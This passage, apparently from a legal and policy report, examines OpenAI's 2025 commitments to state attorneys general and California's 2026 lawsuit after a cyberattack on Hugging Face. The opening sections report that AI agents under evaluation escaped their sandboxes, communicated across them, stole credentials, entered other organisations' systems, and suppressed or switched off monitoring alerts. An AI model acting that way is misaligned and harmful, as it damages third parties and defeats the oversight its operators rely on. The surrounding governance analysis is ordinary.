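| July 16 | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 21 | – | OpenAI announced that its own models had done it |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

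According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That may be true of the attack itself, but OpenAI had earlier warning signs. Its staff had seen agents communicating across sandboxes in May and had investigated suspicious activity in June. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

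The mission-only rule should in principle have governed the decisions of June 27 and July 7, because stopping an evaluation delays the company and the rule bars directors from considering the resulting loss to stockholders. But the rule binds directors, and engineers and incident responders seem to have made these decisions. Nothing public suggests that any director took part. A company can therefore have the rule in its certificate and still make its riskiest decisions at a level where the rule does not apply.

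Directors cannot escape all responsibility that way. Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. If the company's board had no regular way to hear that agents were leaving their sandboxes, a stockholder such as the Foundation could sue. Such cases are hard to win because the directors need only have made a real attempt.

### Whether the SSC was told

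Containing and monitoring models during tests is clearly part of the "safety and security processes and practices" that the SSC oversees. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had heard about the message board in May, the advice of June 27 or the crash of July 4, but as of September nobody outside OpenAI knew.

The memorandum does not clearly require the company to tell the SSC about an incident. The SSC's chair, as an observer, learns what the company's directors learn. He has to ask for anything else, and he could hardly have asked about a message board he had never heard of. The unpublished contract between the company and the Foundation may include a duty to report. If it does not, the company could have kept all three warnings from the SSC without breaking any published promise.

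A state would respond very differently depending on what the SSC knew and did. If the SSC knew in June and let the tests continue, its members made a judgment about risk, and courts defer heavily to such judgments. If managers never told it, the problem lies in the oversight system that the states accepted in 2025, and the Foundation's directors would have to explain why they had not demanded better reporting. If the SSC objected and the company went ahead anyway, the company probably broke its contract with the Foundation.

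OpenAI promised after the attack that the SSC would oversee the investigation. It is still unclear what the committee knew, so its members may be reviewing events in which they had a part. Christiano joined in September, so this possible conflict doesn't apply to him.

### From investigation to subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He added that he was also watching the rest of the AI industry for breaches of state law, including privacy, competition and civil rights law. Later that month he told a conference that the investigation was "a top priority" and that his office was also examining Anthropic, TheWrap reported.

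Some critics had wanted him to start from the memorandum. In the spring, before the attack, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and adherence to its commitments provided independent oversight. Teri Olle, whose group belongs to the coalition, said in a press release from the Economic Security Project that he should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". Little in his public statements about the September investigation suggests he did so.

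Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that it served the subpoena on OpenAI in September, but IBTimes UK dates it to October. Most likely, the office served it in late September and announced it a few days later. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that Bonta revealed it on Thursday, October 1, and the word "Latest" in the headline implies that another authority had already subpoenaed the company. OpenAI said at the time that it would provide information about the attack and its response.

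On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. In October it publicly disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. Bonta later quoted such disclosures against OpenAI.

The subpoena also shows that the memorandum gives Bonta limited access to information. In the first year, senior company staff should have met his office four times and the Foundation's directors should have met it twice, but none of the 21 commitments obliges OpenAI to hand over records of an incident. To get documents, Bonta had to use the same investigative powers he would use on any other business.

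### The complaint

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

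The caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, and neither claim is for breach of contract. Neither the complaint's opening pages nor the press accounts of the suit mention the memorandum. The two claims do not depend on it, but the state could still use it as evidence, for instance to show that OpenAI had assured officials of its safety oversight nine months before the attack.

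Bonta had practical reasons to leave the memorandum out of the lawsuit. The company did not sign it, and it does not allow penalties. The Unfair Competition Law applies to the company directly and does allow them. To enforce the memorandum, he would also have had to prove that the SSC or the directors had failed in their duties, which depends on records OpenAI has not given him. He gave up nothing by waiting, because the memorandum has no end date and reserves his other rights.

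The misleading-statements claim looks strongest. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. OpenAI has since admitted that one kind of monitoring was not running. California must still show that the statements were likely to deceive people. The nuisance claim is harder to prove because most of the harm Bonta warns of, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, has not happened, and OpenAI can reply that it has already tightened its controls.

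The Foundation is an unusual defendant because it doesn't train or test models, yet in the opening pages of the complaint the state refers to it and the company together as "OpenAI". If the case continues, the Foundation may argue that the company alone ran the tests. Bonta's best argument for holding the Foundation responsible is its control of the company, which he fought to preserve in 2025. He could point to its control over the company's directors and its committee's power to require safeguards.

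### "Over 80 times"

According to California Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described it as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. Those phrases suggest 80 attacks, but the complaint refers to losses of control, which could include an agent crossing a boundary inside OpenAI's network without harming anyone. IBTimes UK rightly noted that OpenAI reported these cases and that there is no separate confirmation that each was a cyberattack.

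Some of the 80 incidents were serious. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that in June an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI maintains that it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Without the list, we cannot tell how many of the 80 resemble the Australian case.

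California accuses OpenAI of withholding that list. According to the complaint, the state had received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents (also quoted in Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). NPR reported that the state also alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

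OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts can be true, since a company can hold many briefings and still hand over few documents. OpenAI did give the state the number, which it did not have to volunteer in public. The parties dispute the detail behind the number, which a judge can order OpenAI to produce.

### What California wants from the court

Bonta has asked for injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

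The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion in March. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. If a million people received one, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of assets held for charity, so a judge who wanted to punish OpenAI would have good reason to make the company pay instead.

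The injunction probably matters more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing and development safe. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the court could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. The SSC already has the power to require such safeguards, and the Foundation could use it without waiting for a trial.

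Ho also expected the pretrial exchange of evidence to produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence could include the SSC's minutes and its correspondence with managers, since the Foundation is a defendant. The public would see them only if the parties filed them in court or used them at trial, and the case could settle before then.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

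The first part is fair but incomplete. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models entered systems they should not have, and Bonta's office said in September that it was examining Anthropic too. But Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Other companies' failures are also irrelevant to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. The comparison is even less useful because OpenAI made commitments to California about safety oversight in the memorandum that no other laboratory has made.

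The state's claims were allegations when it filed the complaint. No court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI's public statements are not a formal answer to the complaint.

### Delaware and the other states

California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters, so Delaware had not sued by November 16. Several attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models. Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Detrow and Myrow, who did not name the states, so Delaware may be among them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, served document demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

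Jennings can also act privately. Delaware's version of the commitments includes the same regular meetings with OpenAI, where she could have asked what the SSC knew. Neither office publishes what happens at those meetings, so the lack of a Delaware lawsuit is weak evidence that she has not acted.

Delaware's authority is clearest on the issues that California left out of its two claims. Jennings can sue the Foundation's directors in the Court of Chancery without arguing about which state's law applies, and she could ask the court to examine whether they had made sure that warnings reached the SSC. She would need the same internal records that Bonta has been trying to get. The two offices coordinated during the review of the recapitalization, and if he gets the records first he could share them with her, though a court order protecting OpenAI's confidential documents might limit what he could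 pass on.

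## Do conditions held by a regulator bind more firmly than a company's own rules?

California sued OpenAI under statutes that apply to any business, so its lawsuit does not show whether the 2025 agreements restrain OpenAI more than its own rules would. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. OpenAI cannot release itself from a promise to a state.
2. The official who holds the promise wants to enforce it.
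3. The official can learn that OpenAI has broken it.
4. The remedy hurts enough to deter a breach.

The argument is a comparison, so it also depends on how easily a company can change its internal rules.

### How a company changes its own rules

Policies are the easiest to change, because managers or directors can rewrite them without outside approval. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the company to stop further development once a model reaches the critical level in biology, cyberattack or AI research, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 omits that step and provides only that the company "may" consult outside testers.

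Amending bylaws takes a vote of the stockholders, or of the directors alone if the certificate of incorporation allows it, as most do. The parties to a contract can change it by agreement alone, so the Foundation and the company could rewrite the SSC's contract themselves.

The certificate is harder to change. Under Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the board must first adopt a resolution setting out the amendment and declaring it advisable. Holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, a majority of that class must also approve it in a separate vote.

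The class vote makes it almost impossible for investors to take away the Foundation's right to choose directors. The Foundation owns every Class N share, so it could block an amendment removing that right even if the holders of all the other stock voted for it.

The class vote does not protect everything the attorneys general wanted, however. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a class votes separately only when an amendment changes a special right that the certificate gives to its stock. The mission-only rule is a duty of the directors, so Section 242 would not give the Foundation a separate vote on deleting it. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a public benefit corporation give up its public benefit by an ordinary majority instead of two-thirds. The Foundation's approval right over Article III of the certificate covers both changes.

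A merger can also change a company's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's courts do not apply the Section 242 class vote to mergers. The Foundation's right to block changes that harm its Class N shares covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The approval right over Article III, as quoted in the California Attorney General's memorandum, lacks those words. The full certificate may include them, as such clauses often do, and the Foundation could replace directors who proposed a merger that changed the article.

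All of these protections belong to the Foundation, so its directors can also waive them.

### Anthropic's trust, a purely internal arrangement

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law professor's comparison of corporate structures at leading AI companies, quotes similar missions from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's comes from a web page, OpenAI's from its Charter, and Anthropic's from its certificate of incorporation, which commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

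Anthropic, a rival that makes the AI model Claude, also has a body outside its board to protect that purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

The trustees and Anthropic's board can change most of the trust's terms by agreement. Under a "failsafe" provision, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but the 2023 announcement gave no percentages. Anthropic said it included the failsafe as a precaution because the design was experimental.

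Anthropic's arrangement protects less against investors than OpenAI's but more against insiders. Enough of Anthropic's stockholders could overrule its trustees, whereas OpenAI's other stockholders cannot vote away the Class N rights. But Anthropic's trustees do not share in the company's profits, while nine of the eleven people who control OpenAI's Class N shares are directors of the company they supervise.

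No state official is a party to the trust. If Anthropic's stockholders assembled the supermajority, they would not have to give an attorney general three weeks' notice. This may soon matter more, because Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public offering in the autumn of 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A public offering would change which stockholders could form the supermajority.

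### Can OpenAI release itself?

OpenAI's directors can change a bylaw at a single meeting, but they need California's written consent to end the memorandum. This is the strongest argument that a regulator's conditions bind more firmly than a company's own rules. The argument is less certain in Delaware, where it is unclear whether OpenAI signed anything.

A state can only hold OpenAI to its promises as written, and several of them include exceptions. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and the company can leave California if its directors' duties require it. However, charity law still requires the Foundation's directors to justify using an exception, and California would have notice of a move.

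OpenAI could also seek relief from Congress. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government override state regulation of AI and receive information from AI companies in return, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. Whether such a law would override the memorandum would depend on its wording, but a 1995 US Supreme Court ruling on airlines is a useful precedent. Federal law bars states from regulating airlines' prices and services. When customers sued American Airlines for devaluing their frequent-flyer miles, the Court ruled that they could not use an Illinois consumer-protection law but could sue for breach of contract, because the airline had set the contract's terms itself.

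By that reasoning, a federal law could end Bonta's unfair-competition claim and leave the memorandum in force. OpenAI would argue that California extracted the memorandum as a regulator, so its terms were not voluntary in the way an airline's are. The outcome is uncertain, but OpenAI would find it much harder to persuade Congress and then a judge than to amend a bylaw.

### Does the state want to enforce?

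Both states have economic reasons to go easy on OpenAI. On the day the deal closed, Delaware's Senator Chris Coons praised it for reinforcing the state's position in corporate governance and said he looked forward to "OpenAI calling Delaware home for many years" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the deal itself showed how much influence a corporation can have, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

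The attorney general seems more likely to enforce these promises than the Foundation's directors, who could also do so. The directors would have to act against a company on whose board most of them sit, and the Foundation's stake and warrant gain value as the company grows. Bonta has sued OpenAI, while the Foundation is not known to have taken any legal action against it.

That lawsuit only partly supports the premise, because Bonta did not sue under the memorandum. He has shown that he will challenge OpenAI, but neither he nor Jennings has yet shown that they will do so over one of the 2025 promises.

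### Can the state learn of a breach?

This is the weakest premise. California complains that OpenAI has told it little about the 80 or more losses of control, though OpenAI says it has cooperated. The Associated Press reported that Bonta wrote in the complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

The state has a little support in paragraph 18 of the memorandum, on regular meetings, which requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". An agent that breaks out of its test environment is part of OpenAI's operations, so the state could argue that withholding an account of the incidents was itself a breach. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers only preparation for scheduled meetings and does not entitle the state to internal records.

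People inside OpenAI have better access, but they too missed the Hugging Face attack at first. A state has less routine information than the SSC, but it can subpoena records and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The SSC and the states would work best together if the SSC's members told the attorneys general when the company ignored the committee, but the memorandum does not require this.

### Does the remedy hurt?

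The memorandum sets no fines, and a court would probably order OpenAI to do what it had already promised. A company that expects only that order loses little by not complying until someone catches it.

A breach of the certificate can have a more immediate effect, because Delaware courts generally treat an act that violates a certificate as void. If the company sold, without the Foundation's approval, stock that could vote on directors, the buyers' shares might be invalid. Delaware has procedures for curing some such defects, but few investors would want to depend on them. The annual report lacks this protection, because a missing report does not invalidate anything.

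A state can hurt OpenAI through its investors. Teri Olle of Economic Security California argued in the Economic Security Project's release that OpenAI would be a "potential liability" for current and future investors until Bonta intervened. Olle wanted him to intervene and so had reason to emphasize the risk, but investors do care about it. If a state accused OpenAI of breaking the terms on which it obtained its new structure, the accusation would cast doubt on the stock itself.

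OpenAI is also short of willing investors now. By November 2026 it had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest funding round, Mint reported, and had cut its target to $20 billion. The round valued it at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it wanted. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore strongest when OpenAI is looking for money, as it was in October 2025.

### Three commitments compared

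The four premises do not apply equally to every promise. The table below compares three promises: the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which is in the certificate and both state agreements; the SSC's approval right, which depends on a private contract and the agreements; and the annual report, which depends on the agreements alone.

| Question | Appointing directors | SSC's approval right | Annual report |
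|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Nobody without the Foundation's consent; the states get 21 days' notice | The Foundation and the company, after notice to California | California and the Foundation together; Delaware's terms are unclear |
| Who can sue? | The Foundation and other stockholders; the states through charity law or the agreements | The Foundation can sue the company; the states can sue the Foundation or its directors | Only the states |
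| Who would notice a breach? | The directors and investors, almost at once | The SSC, if managers tell it | Anyone |
| Does it survive the company's insolvency? | Perhaps for a time | Probably not | The Foundation's promise does, but the company may not be able to report |
| Does it survive a new attorney general? | Yes | The contract does, with less outside pressure | On paper |

The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors is the firmest of the three, mainly because of the certificate. If investors tried to appoint their own director, the Foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who the directors were, and the certificate would settle the question. The states matter more if the Foundation's directors want to give the right away, because the certificate allows that but an attorney general could challenge the decision as a breach of their duty to the mission.

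Insolvency would weaken the right. In 1986, a federal appeals court found in the bankruptcy of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville that stockholders normally keep their power to elect directors, but suggested that a judge could deny them that power if the company was insolvent, because their shares would then have no value. A reorganization plan could also cancel the Class N shares along with the rest of the stock.

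The SSC's approval right is the commitment that matters most for safety and the hardest to check. If managers released a model without asking the SSC, its members would probably notice, because releases are public. But they might never hear about a decision to continue a dangerous internal test. California can see from its copy of the contract what the company should ask the SSC to approve, but not whether it asked.

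If the company went bankrupt and a judge let it abandon the contract, the Foundation could claim compensation for the breach. A right to approve releases has no market price, so the claim might be worth very little. The states could still hold the Foundation to its promises about the SSC, but the company would no longer owe the committee anything under the contract.

A missed annual report is easy to prove and easy for a judge to correct, but only the two states can make OpenAI publish one. OpenAI could also satisfy the wording with a report mostly about its charitable grants, and the states would then have to argue that the report did not "demonstrate" progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain expects the grants to feature prominently because they are what OpenAI most likes to discuss.

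The state is therefore most clearly needed for the least important of the three commitments. State involvement could add the most protection to the approval right, but the state knows too little to provide that protection reliably.

### Do the two kinds of rule work better together?

They usually do, because the two have different weaknesses. The certificate still applies if an attorney general loses interest, and the state can act if the Foundation's directors give up rights they should keep.

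Some invented numbers illustrate the possible gain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the Foundation's directors wrongly give up the Class N shares over the next ten years, and a 30% chance that the attorneys general in office would let them. Suppose also that a lawsuit would succeed. If the two risks were independent, the protection would fail 6% of the time, compared with 20% if it depended on the directors alone. But the same pressures could affect both groups, such as a financial crisis at OpenAI that the states did not want to make worse. If the attorneys general stood aside in 60% of the cases in which the directors gave way, the protection would fail 12% of the time, which is still a large improvement.

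A state agreement adds less to a company's own rules when it copies their weaknesses. The memorandum does this by letting the company's board judge its own directors' independence and by tying the SSC's approval right to OpenAI's earlier practice.

Enforcement can also make a company promise less. The Frontier Governance Framework, which carries state penalties, is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the difference, but any company would be careful about what it put in a document a state could use against it. The attorneys general avoided this problem in part by negotiating the 2025 terms when OpenAI needed their cooperation.

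Not for Private Gain made the related point that the attorneys general may now supervise OpenAI more in practice, even though their role is narrower because the Foundation controls less of the business directly. They have specific terms to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them, whereas before the recapitalization they had broad powers that they could leave unused.

### What supporters and critics concluded

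The two attorneys general presented the deal as a success for safety. Jennings said OpenAI had accepted a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice.

Thirteen months later, Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", the Los Angeles Times reported. If he is right, the concessions did not ensure what he had said they would. They gave the SSC and the company's directors powers and duties, but that does not necessarily change how thousands of employees work. His allegations are still untested, and the 2025 agreement may have prevented other harms.

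Senator Coons approved of both parts of the deal, which kept a nonprofit in control and gave the company the flexibility to compete. He described the nonprofit as focused on "Americans' best interests", although its mission is to benefit all of humanity. He did not mention that few of its directors serve only the nonprofit.

OpenAI has maintained throughout that its structure is lawful and serves the mission. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, its lawyers expressed confidence that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). Its web page on the structure says the Foundation's stock and warrant position it to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Microsoft owned slightly more stock at closing, so that claim depends on the warrant or on Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the Foundation's.

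In 2025, Not for Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, and a year later it called the restructuring a "major loss for the public". These judgments are consistent because they compare the restructuring with different starting points.

| Feature | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Final structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
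| Nonprofit control | Yes, over management | No | Over safety and security, and through the choice of directors |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Pledge to stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Not by default | Yes, though not in the certificate |

The attorneys general recovered something on five of the six features, but they did not recover the Foundation's right to govern AGI or the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license. Not for Private Gain is right that this was a serious loss, because the for-profit subsidiary was originally a way to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern. The group acknowledged that the right to govern AGI might have been hard to reconcile with a public offering.

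Public Citizen rejected the whole arrangement before the deal closed. It described the nonprofit as "little more than a rubber stamp" and asked the attorneys general to dissolve it and give its assets, including control of the company, to independent charities. Its evidence included OpenAI's reversal on regulation, the appointment of a BlackRock executive to the nonprofit's board, and a reported plan for OpenAI to invest in a brain-interface company that Altman was co-founding.

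Public Citizen argues that strong nonprofit rights weaken supervision of the company's managers if the nonprofit is not independent. The company answers to the Foundation instead of to ordinary stockholders, so if the Foundation simply follows the company, neither one supervises the managers. A state agreement that protects the Foundation's control would then protect the managers too.

Kolter's testimony about two formal delays rebuts only the strongest version of this view. The Foundation may still give way when a great deal of money is involved. Transferring control to an independent charity would have addressed the objection better than any training for directors, but OpenAI would almost certainly have fought the transfer in court, and the attorneys general might have lost.

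Critics in California had a precedent for transferring assets to independent foundations. After Blue Cross of California moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, CalMatters reported. A similar transfer at OpenAI would have secured money for charity, but unless it also transferred control, nobody outside the company would have had the power to stop a model release.

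The experts CalMatters interviewed were more cautious. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a "pretty active role", but said its value would depend on who served on it, how active they were and what ties they had to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and worried that other startups would copy the structure to avoid taxes.

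Bartlett's questions have partial answers. OpenAI had named four members of the SSC before the deal, and all but Kolter were also company directors. If all four have stayed and Christiano is the fifth, three of the five are still company directors. The mission-only rule covers them when they act for the SSC, but most of the committee would be judging the safety of products they also help the company sell. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded in October 2026 that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".
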